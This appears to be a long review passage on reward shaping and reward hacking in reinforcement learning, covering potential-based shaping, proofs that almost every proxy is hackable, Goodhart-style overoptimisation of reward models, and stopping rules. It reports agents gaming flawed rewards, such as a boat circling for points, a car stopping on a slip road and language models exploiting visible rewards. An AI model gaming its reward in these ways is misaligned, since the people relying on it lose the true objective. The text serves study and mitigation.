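Whether an agent exploits a flawed reward can depend as much on its skill as on its foresight. The CoastRunners boat had to hold a tight circle and time its laps so that it hit the targets as they reappeared. A clumsier agent might have missed the targets and scored less in the lagoon than by following the course. Its designers would then have had no evidence that the score was flawed. An agent that explores little may never enter the lagoon.

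More optimisation can help with some failures and worsen others, depending on whether the best policy under the shaped reward also serves the objective. If it does, a stronger learner can get past a worse policy that a weaker one would settle for. The arm that held on to its brick, for example, would probably have benefited from better exploration, because stacking earned more reward once the arm achieved it. But when the best policy under the shaped reward doesn't serve the objective, a stronger learner moves closer to that policy, and a weak learner may look well behaved only because it hasn't reached it. A successful test with a weak learner therefore gives little assurance about using the same reward with a stronger one.

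A team also cannot rely on correcting each fault as it appears. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that treats obsessive compulsive disorder and is rewarded partly for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a short time. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the system earns the most by repeating short exercises and never moving on to longer ones. They accept that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this, but the system might then pursue another intermediate goal, which the provider would also have to find and correct.

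## When does shaping leave the best policy unchanged?

An agent that gets a bonus for each step toward the goal can collect it repeatedly by stepping back and forth in front of the goal, if stepping back carries no penalty. The designer can prevent this by penalizing the step back. In 1999, Ng and colleagues worked out how large the penalty must be and proved that a bonus balanced in this way never changes which policies are best.

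### A potential for every state

The method starts from a potential, a number Φ(s) that the designer assigns to each state s. States that look closer to success get higher potentials. The shaping reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent trains on R + F, where R is the original reward and F is the shaping reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, likens the potential to a landscape. Without discounting, the agent gains shaping reward for every metre it climbs and loses the same amount for every metre it descends, so a walk that returns to its starting point earns no net shaping reward.

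Discounting makes the sum longer, but most of it still cancels. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. After N steps only the two ends of this "telescoping" sum remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

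If the run goes on for ever and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. It is also zero if the run ends in a state with a potential of zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount:

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

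Subtracting the same number from every policy's score doesn't change their ranking, so the shaped and original rewards have the same best policies. The gaps between scores stay the same too, so a policy that falls 2 points short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 2 points short under the original.

The γ in the formula must be the learner's own discount factor. Leaving it out is an easy mistake, and the resulting reward, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), exceeds the correct one by (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. The agent can therefore gain by staying in states with high potential.

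### The five cells repaired

In the row of five cells, the designer now replaces the naive bonus with Φ = −0.3 × distance to the goal, and keeps the reward of 1 for arriving and the discount factor of 0.9. The goal has a potential of 0, the cell beside it −0.3, and the cell two short of it −0.6. An agent that starts two cells short and walks to the goal collects shaping rewards of

[0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.6] + 0.9 × [0.9 × 0 + 0.3] = 0.33 + 0.27 = 0.6.

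If it paces for ever between its cell and the next, each step forward pays 0.33 and each step back costs 0.24, for a total of

(0.33 − 0.9 × 0.24) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.114 / 0.19 = 0.6.

Both agents collect exactly 0.6 from shaping, so their totals differ only in the real reward. Walking to the goal is worth 0.9 more than pacing, as it was before the designer added the shaping reward.

| Behaviour from two cells short | Real reward only | With the naive bonus of 0.3 | With the potential |
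|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.90 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Turn back once beside the goal, then finish | 0.73 | 1.49 | 1.33 |
| Pace for ever | 0 | 1.58 | 0.60 |

The size of the hint no longer affects the ranking either. With Φ = −3 × distance, both agents would collect 6, and the difference would still be 0.9. Unlike the naive bonus, a potential has no threshold above which it becomes harmful.

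Pacing still earns some shaping reward on each lap, 0.114 on the first. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of shaping rewards that change during training, points out that a cycle can earn shaping reward when there is discounting, contrary to the common statement that it earns none. The theorem guarantees only that repeating a cycle earns no more shaping reward than any other behaviour would from the same starting state. An agent that stood still two cells short would also collect 0.6, at 0.06 per step.

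The same repair works for the car that earned 0.1 for every step in the lane centre. If the designer sets Φ to 0.1 in the lane centre and 0 elsewhere, and doesn't discount, the car earns 0.1 when it enters the centre and loses 0.1 when it leaves. If it moves over for a cyclist, it loses 0.1 and gets it back when it returns. A twenty-minute drive no longer earns more than a ten-minute one.

### Why other formulas come without a guarantee

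Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping reward is sure to preserve the best policies if the designer knows nothing about the environment's dynamics (which states each action leads to, and with what probability).

The case without discounting shows why. Suppose a shaping reward adds up to 3 along one route from state A to state B, and 5 along another. In some environment, both routes exist and the original reward makes the first better by 1. Adding the shaping reward makes the second better by 1, so the best policy changes. A shaping reward that is safe in every environment must therefore have the same total along all routes between the same two states. The designer can then pick any reference state and define Φ(s) as the total shaping reward on the way from there to s. The shaping reward for each step equals the change in Φ, so the safe reward is potential-based.

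Other bonuses can also leave the best policy unchanged, as the naive bonus of 0.2 did in the row of five cells. But the designer could establish that only by working through the row, with its particular discount factor and its reward of 1 at the goal. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same conclusion by writing the search for a best policy as a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The agent can't influence the shaping total when the reward is potential-based, but the designer would have to fit any other form of shaping reward to the environment's transition probabilities.

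Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the result by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in one given task. This gives a designer who knows the task's dynamics well more ways to change the reward safely. In most applications of reinforcement learning, the designer doesn't know the dynamics that well, which is one reason for learning by trial and error.

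### Choosing the potential

The theorem holds for any Φ, so it gives no guidance on which to choose. Ng and colleagues suggest approximating V*(s), the total reward that the best policy would collect from s onward. In the row of five cells, V* is 1 beside the goal, then 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 further back. With Φ = V*, every step towards the goal, including the last, has a shaped reward of exactly 0, and every step away has a negative one. For example, turning back from the cell beside the goal has a shaped reward of −0.19. The agent can therefore tell a right step from a wrong one by the immediate reward alone.

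A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ is a rough estimate. Ng and colleagues tried one on a square grid where each step cost 1 and a move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the number of rows and columns still to cross, divided by 0.8 to allow for the stray moves. In a second grid, the agent had to visit four numbered flags in order before the goal. The potential there was

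Φ(s) = −t × (4.5 − n) / 5,

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of how many steps the goal is away. If t is 40, each flag pays 8. The state records which flags the agent has, so it can't earn the 8 again by walking over the same flag. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, report that a potential based on V* made the agent learn to reach the series of goals faster. The robot that kept touching the football needed a similar record. If having the ball raised its potential, losing the ball would cost as much as winning it had paid, and repeated touches would bring no profit.

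### A hint is a starting estimate

Q-learning, like many learning algorithms, keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. Wiewiora proved that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping whose table starts at zero behaves like an unshaped Q-learner whose entries Q(s, a) start at Φ(s).

The first step in the row of cells shows the equivalence. The shaped learner moves from two cells short of the goal to the cell beside it and receives 0.33, so its estimate of 0 was too low by 0.33. The unshaped learner receives nothing, but it started with estimates of −0.6 for the first cell and −0.3 for the next, so its estimate was too low by 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.6, which is also 0.33. Given the same experience, the two learners make the same correction every time, so their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. They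 therefore choose alike if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates, as they do under nearly all the usual rules.

Sutton and Barto wanted such hints to go into the starting value estimates. A potential puts them there through the reward, so the textbook objection to shaping largely doesn't apply here. Wiewiora recommends that designers with a small table set the starting values directly and skip the shaping. A car that takes camera images as input has no such table, so a shaping reward may be the more practical way to supply the hint.

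The equivalence also shows that a potential can't replace the lasting bonus that the forgetful bird needed. If an agent plans all the way ahead in its own model, a potential doesn't change its best plan in that model. Grześ makes a related point about R-max, an algorithm that learns a model and plans in it. The potentials of states that R-max has already explored don't affect its exploration, however informative they are. Only the potentials of unexplored states can guide it.

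### Advice about actions

Designers often want to give hints that don't fit the form Φ(s). Researchers have extended the theorem to several of these, but each extension has a condition or a drawback.

A driving instructor's hint may be about an action, such as braking, more than a state. The potential then becomes Φ(s, a), and the telescoping sum leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. The learner's estimates are too low by a different amount for each action, so it can't just choose the action with the highest estimate. Forbes and colleagues explain that the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates for the guarantee to hold. The designer must then change the learning program as well as the reward.

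A method proposed in 2015 was meant to turn any ordinary reward function into a potential of this kind. Forbes and colleagues recount that, seven years later, other researchers found a flaw in the method. It keeps the first action of a run optimal under the original reward, but later actions may not be.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may also want to improve Φ while the agent learns, for instance by updating it from the agent's own experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the agent evaluates each potential at the time it visits the state:

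F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time when it arrived in s′. The potential added when the agent arrives in a state is then the same one subtracted when it leaves, so the sum telescopes as before. The proof shows that the agent can find the best policy even if the potential never converges, although other researchers had argued that the potential must converge before the agent can.

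One drawback of changing Φ during training is that the shaping no longer amounts to a set of starting estimates. Each change can redirect the agent's exploration, so a badly chosen update late in training can still waste time. A more practical problem arises with experience replay, a technique many systems use, in which they store past steps and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee fails if the program recalculates the potential of the state the agent reached but keeps an old potential for the state it left.

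The damage can be severe even in the row of five cells. Suppose the designer reduces the potential from −0.3 × distance to −0.1 × distance, and the program mixes the two versions in this way. A step forward from two cells short then gives a reward of 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.6 = 0.51. The step back gives 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.3 = 0.12, when it should be negative. Pacing forever now has a return of 3.25 and walking to the goal has a return of 1.68, so the original fault is back, although both versions of the potential were safe.

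The program can avoid this by recalculating both potentials from the current Φ. The learner then has a valid potential-based reward at any moment, but its problem changes slightly after every update. Bahrpeyma regards the effect on learning as an open question.

### Bonuses for exploring

Intrinsic motivation rewards are ones a learning system generates for itself, usually for reaching new or surprising states. They can easily change the best policy. Forbes and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for seeing things it couldn't predict and kept watching a screen of random flashing images. Such a reward depends on everything the agent has seen, so it can't be expressed using a potential over single states.

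Potential-based intrinsic motivation adds each exploration bonus to the reward when the agent earns it, then subtracts the accumulated total, adjusted for discounting, on the last step of the run, so the net exploration reward for every run is zero. A more general version spreads the subtraction over the run. In two small test environments, the methods kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and in some cases sped up training.

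The methods work only for tasks that end, and only if the bonus at each step does not depend on what the agent does later. The second condition rules out most rewards for "empowerment", the agent's ability to influence its future. A large deduction at the end of a long run may also undo the encouragement the bonuses gave. Bahrpeyma reports that in the game Montezuma's Revenge, corrections of this kind did no better than exploring without shaping. A 2025 method that continually corrects the bonus using the learner's own estimates kept the benefit. It relies on those estimates and assumes that training ends in a stable policy.

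### Taking the bonus back only after success

In *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), an agent followed instructions in a grid world, such as putting a red ball next to a green key. It earned a bonus, at most once per run, for each relevant smaller task it completed, such as going to the red ball. If it succeeded, it lost the bonuses on the final step, so every successful run had its original return. If it failed, it kept them, because the authors wanted to avoid penalizing an agent that had made some progress. Removing the bonuses from failed runs too would have made their return zero whatever the agent had achieved, which might have slowed learning.

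Because failed runs keep their bonuses, the designer has to make sure that no failure pays better than success. Mirchandani and colleagues do this by keeping the bonus λ small:

λ < γᴴ r_H / K

K is the number of possible smaller tasks, H is the longest a run can last, and r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last moment. In one of their environments, a run could last 128 steps, and the reward for success fell from 20 to 2 over that time. With 36 smaller tasks, the bonus would have to stay below 2/36, or about 0.056, even without discounting. A bonus that small may not teach the agent much. The researchers therefore relax the bound using knowledge about the task, such as how quickly a good agent finishes, so the guarantee again depends on what the designer knows about the environment.

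The bound also assumes that a good agent can always succeed, so it compares one failed run with one successful run. If even the best policy sometimes fails through bad luck, a policy that succeeds slightly less often but collects more bonuses when it fails could still earn more reward on average. Within its assumptions, the method helped the agent learn faster in most of the six test environments. It helped little in the one with over 1.5 million possible instructions, and not at all in one where the smaller tasks were about as hard as the whole task.

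The simplest option is to remove the shaping reward during training. Forbes and colleagues describe a method, PIES, that gradually lowers the weight of the shaping reward to zero. Any shaping reward can be used, because the agent finishes its training on the original reward. However, the designer has to decide when to remove it, since the agent may not have learned enough to earn the original reward if it is removed too early, and will have little time to unlearn a bad habit if it is removed too late.

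### What happens when a run ends

In practice, designers most easily lose the guarantee through the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which the proof dropped. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first gives no real reward but has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Entering the first yields 1,000γ and entering the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops.

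Choosing where to measure distance from can cause the same problem, even when the choice looks harmless. Suppose the designer of the five cells measures distance to a wall five cells beyond the goal. The potential is now −2.1 two cells short of the goal and −1.5 at the goal. Starting two cells short, an agent that paces forever collects 2.1 in shaping reward. Walking to the goal collects 0.885 in shaping reward and 0.9 in real reward, a total of 1.785, so the agent paces. The cells have the same order and spacing as before, and setting the goal's potential to zero is enough to fix the reward.

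Time limits need the same treatment, because a run that stops after a fixed number of steps can end in any state. The resulting reward can look like a bug. With the sound potential of −0.3 × distance, an agent that runs out of time in the first cell receives 1.2 on its final step, even though it has made no progress. This reward makes the run's shaping total the same as that of other runs, and removing it would remove the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

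The rule matters even more when several agents learn together. Grześ discusses a game in which two agents can settle on a payoff of 10 or 9. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. If the designer gives a large potential to the state with a payoff of −10 and doesn't cancel it at the end, going there becomes an equilibrium too. Even a correct potential guarantees less for several agents than for one. Devlin and Kudenko explain that it preserves the set of equilibria but can change which of them the agents reach, so a group might settle on 9 with shaping and on 10 without it.

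### A best policy that the learner never finds

The theorem concerns the ranking of policies, and a learner may never find the best one. Take the repaired row of cells and a simple Q-learner that replaces each estimate with the newest value and always chooses the action with the highest estimate. All its estimates start at zero. Two cells from the goal, it steps forward and records 0.33. Suppose it then turns back. The reward for that step is −0.24, and the learner adds 0.9 × 0.33 for the step that follows, so it records 0.057 for turning back. Its estimate for stepping to the goal is still zero because it has never tried that action. From then on it turns back every time and moves between the same two cells forever, although finishing would be worth 1.3.

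The best policy under this reward is still to walk to the goal, but the learner fails because it never explores. Adding 2 to the potential of every cell except the goal also preserves the best policy, and it happens to let this learner succeed. The learner then records −0.32 for turning back, which is less than zero, so it tries the goal on its next visit.

Wiewiora's equivalence explains the difference, since the larger potential has the same effect as more optimistic starting estimates. He cites earlier work showing that a learner whose estimates start too low may take exponentially long to find a goal. If they start too high, and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. Bahrpeyma reports a similar effect with neural networks. Adding a constant to the potential made shaping more effective in experiments, although in the idealised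 theory the constant does not change which policy is best.

The theorem holds even when the potential is wrong. With Φ = +0.3 × distance, an agent two cells from the goal loses 0.33 for stepping towards it. A more likely mistake is to use straight-line distance in a maze, which draws the agent into any dead end that points towards the exit. With enough experience, the agent would overcome either mistake, but a team with a fixed budget may run out of time first.

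Bahrpeyma's review separates the question of whether shaping is safe from whether it helps, and finds good answers mainly about safety. The theorems it covers don't determine how a learner behaves in a limited time, what happens when a neural network is trained on a changing reward, or how fast a designer can safely change that reward. Potential-based shaping removes one cause of failure, but a designer still has to test whether it helps.

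### The reward underneath

The theorem's most serious limit is that it preserves the best policy of whatever reward the designer starts with. If the boat in CoastRunners had received an added potential-based reward for progress round the course, circling in the lagoon would still have had the same advantage in score. The shaping might have delayed the discovery of the lagoon, or even kept a weak learner from finding it, but a strong enough optimiser would still have ended up there.

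In the car example, the twenty-minute drive could score 1,300 with the original lane bonus, against 700 for the ten-minute drive. Suppose the designer keeps that reward and adds shaping from a potential based on the remaining distance, which is −50 at the start and 0 at the station. Both scores rise by 50, to 1,350 and 750. The slower drive still leads by 600 because the formula counts the lane bonus as part of the task.

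Turning the lane bonus itself into a potential removes that advantage, but the two drives then score the same because the original reward has no term for time, so the passenger can still miss the train. No choice of Φ can supply that term, since every policy would collect the same total from it. A designer who wants the car to hurry has to change the original reward and decide how much a minute is worth.

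The guarantee also requires the original reward to stay in the sum. Bahrpeyma distinguishes shaping from methods that replace the task reward, for example with a model trained on human preferences. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy under such a model is also the best policy for the task. The designer can add a potential to the model's scores to speed up learning, but the highest-scoring policy will stay the same, even if it exploits the model's errors.

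## Can a measurable proxy be safe to optimise?

Potential-based shaping can't repair a faulty proxy, so the proxy has to be safe to maximise. A proxy that captures only part of the objective would be safe if increasing it never reduced the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this condition and proves that almost no proxy meets it.

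### A strict definition of safety

Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if the proxy ranks some policy π above another policy π′ while the true reward ranks π′ above π. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. The definition allows two policies to score equally under one reward and differently under the other.

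Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much. Roughly, a proxy can leave out details if together they matter less than any detail it includes.

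But the example assumes that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It could also choose at random each day whether to clean. Cleaning only the attic, on 60 per cent of days, scores an average of 0.6 a day under both the true reward and the two-room proxy. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, scores 1 a day under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher, so it is hackable.

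### Why random choice breaks nearly every proxy

The theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and all policies that choose an action based only on the current state, including those that choose at random. If two reward functions are unhackable on this set, they are equivalent or at least one is trivial. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order. For instance, the true reward plus a potential-based term is equivalent to the true reward. A trivial reward gives every policy the same expected return. A reward that is always zero is trivial, and therefore safe, but a system can't learn anything from it.

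The proof relies on the fact that expected return is linear in visits. To calculate it, one multiplies the reward for each action in each state by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted, and adds up the results. Take an agent that divides its time among three states. The true reward for a step in each is (1, 0, 0), and the proxy is (1, 0.2, 0). An agent with time shares of (0.2, 0, 0.8) earns an average of 0.20 under both. If it moves to (0.1, 0.9, 0), the proxy rises to

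0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28,

while the true reward falls by half, to 0.10.

If the agent gives up a share δ of its time in the first state and gains a share ε in the second, the true reward falls by δ and the proxy changes by 0.2ε − δ. The proxy therefore rises whenever ε is more than five times δ. If the designer reduces the proxy's weight on the second state from 0.2 to 0.01, ε has to be more than a hundred times δ, but an agent that can mix its behaviour freely can still make δ small enough to meet that condition. The conflict disappears only when the weight is exactly zero, which makes the proxy identical to the true reward.

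The same reasoning applies to larger environments. Each reward function has a direction in the space of visit counts along which its return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in visits raises one return and lowers the other, and random policies are varied enough to make that change. Skalse and colleagues show that this still holds when only nearly optimal policies under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, are considered, because both sets allow small changes in every direction.

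The theorem doesn't determine how much harm the conflict does. If the agent in the example can spend all its time in the first state, any policy within 0.05 of the highest proxy return spends at least 93.75 per cent of its time there, so it loses at most 0.0625 of the true reward. The harm is greater if the first state is hard to reach. For example, if the environment allows only (0.2, 0, 0.8), (0.1, 0.9, 0) and mixtures of the two, the best policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward.

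Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change along the way. A hackable proxy is therefore one that could lead to hacking, and only experiments can establish how often it does.

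### Goodhart's law and more capable agents

People usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about British monetary policy. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that the true reward will rise with the proxy at first and then fall as optimisation continues.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a true reward, which the researchers also defined. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. In five of the nine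 cases, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

In one traffic simulation, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The true reward was based on short journeys, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge with little disturbance to other traffic, but larger ones learned to stop their own car on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway then kept their speed, which raised the average, but the stopped car's passengers never arrived. The smaller networks' results showed no sign of this change.

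Pan and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between proxy and true reward in nearly all the cases they checked, including cases with hacking, so a weak correlation doesn't explain most of these failures. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector performed close to chance on at least one of five tasks.

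Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be wrong, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. Whether one of the five is a failure also depends on whose objective counts, and many patients would call it a success. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. The larger network reduced the risk further, but the extra insulin it used cost more than it saved in hospital bills.

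More capable agents don't always do worse. In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting also raised the game score, because larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of small grid worlds and found mixed results. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off one rewarded square, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The models had no description of the task, so some failures may be misunderstandings. But when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward, the gap between that reward and the hidden performance score widened. The models already knew enough to earn some reward, and they settled on a strategy that earned it before they found a safer one.

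### Measuring the rise and fall

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise the language model against its scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this optimisation can go. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise against a proxy and check every result against the gold model.

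They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The gold score, starting from zero, closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
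reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects the early gain and β the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Halving β would double both the safe distance and the gain at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

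Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than Pan and colleagues' results might suggest. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

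Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true score by itself. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true score on average. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but the true score still rises. For the true score to fall, the proxy must have another kind of error, such as one that is larger for unusual answers.

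*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula predicted how often a model's answers beat human ones with half the error of a simple quadratic. GPT-4 judged which answers were better, so this study also used a model in place of human judges. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

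### A sound shaping reward on a faulty proxy

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a world small enough to account for every error in the proxy. A robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four with dirt and one with a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover dirt with a rug. The proxy imitates a cheap sensor by counting the cells that don't look dirty, so it starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward counts the units that reach the bin.

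Osei trained the robot on increases in the proxy and added potential-based shaping for getting closer to the next dirt or the bin. After 500 training runs, the robot covered two units of dirt and delivered none, for a reported proxy score of 23 and a true reward of 0. The proxy favoured hiding dirt even without the shaping, because covering dirt raises the sensor's count as much as removing it and saves a trip to the bin.

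The gap between proxy and true reward follows an exact rule:

rise in proxy = units delivered + cost.

Every unit that stops looking dirty adds 1 to the proxy, and it must end up in the bin, under a rug or with the robot. Osei then subtracted 2 from the training reward for each unit under a rug, and another 2 if the robot still held dirt at the end. After 800 runs, the robot no longer covered anything. It delivered two of the four units and again scored 23 on the proxy.

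Some of the reported figures don't agree. Osei describes the new policy as free of abandoned dirt, but reports a cost of 1 with no rugs, so the robot must have ended the run holding a unit. For the first robot, Osei reports a rise of 2, which would give a final proxy score of 22, not 23. The proof of the rule doesn't depend on these figures.

The rule explains why the penalty helps. Over a full run, leaving shaping and discounting aside, the training reward adds up to

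(units delivered + cost) − 2 × cost = units delivered − cost.

The robot never receives the true reward directly, but anyone who can detect every rug and every undelivered load can also work out how much dirt reached the bin. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about proxies whose loopholes the designer can't list.

Demonstrations also helped the robot. Half of each training batch came from 20 runs in which the dirt went to the bin. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance slipped back towards that of the first robot. The results don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the demonstrations. Osei also trained and tested on a single layout, so the method might fail in a different room.

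### Limiting the set of policies

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants to optimise a proxy must limit either the possible policies or the optimisation. Limiting the policies can work in the three-state example. If the agent must pick one state and stay there, the true returns are 1, 0 and 0, and the proxy returns are 1, 0.2 and 0. The proxy breaks the tie between the last two policies but doesn't reverse the order of any pair, so it is unhackable.

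Skalse and colleagues proved that, on a finite set of policies, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, they always do. If the true reward ranks one policy above the other, a proxy that does not score them equally must either give the same order or reverse it.

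The theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists, but designers may not be able to measure it, or to recognise it without knowing the true reward. Training also usually adjusts the probabilities of actions by small amounts, so the policies it can reach don't form a small fixed list. The result is more relevant when a team is choosing among ten trained policies, but with so few, the team may be able to measure the true reward of each directly.

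Osei suggests restricting behaviour instead, by ending a run or blocking actions once the cost reaches a limit K. In every run, the number of units delivered would then be at least the rise in the proxy minus K. Osei hasn't yet tested this on a trained robot.

### Stopping before the fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why the true reward can rise and then fall as training raises the proxy. Each policy can be plotted as a point according to how often it takes each action in each state, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward rises too. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it,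 and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each turn also reduces how much proxy reward the agent gains for a given change in behaviour.

This gives a rule for when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction.

In the three-state example, the angle is about 11 degrees and the right-hand side is 0.141. The move from (0.2, 0, 0.8) to (0.1, 0.9, 0) gains 0.08 over a distance of 1.21, or 0.066 per unit, so the rule forbids it. If the agent instead shifts a tenth of its time from the third state to the first, it gains 0.71 per unit and may continue.

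Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. For each true reward, they built a series of proxies that moved gradually towards an unrelated reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points. Real designers don't draw rewards at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often such falls happen in practice. The rule prevented every fall, but the agents lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is designed to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy, so it often stops an agent when the actual true reward would have kept rising.

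If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds and the fall can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or another expensive measure of the true reward. The designer also needs the policy's visit counts, which are hard to estimate in a large environment.

A team that can make such measurements might prefer to check the true reward at intervals and stop when it drops. This works best if the true reward never recovers after a drop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the true reward has at most one turning point if a single setting controls the strength of optimisation and raising that setting always favours higher proxy scores. Best-of-n sampling roughly meets these conditions. A reinforcement learning run may not, because training can change direction many times. Sudden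 drops like those Pan and colleagues observed would also leave little time to react.

### Staying near a trusted policy

Designers usually choose a proxy with familiar behaviour in mind. Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow when people drive normally, but a car could also raise it by parking on a slip road. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a model of human driving. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions this policy visits. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A mediocre result that still beats the base policy doesn't count as hacking, although it could violate Skalse and colleagues' stricter condition.

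They prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

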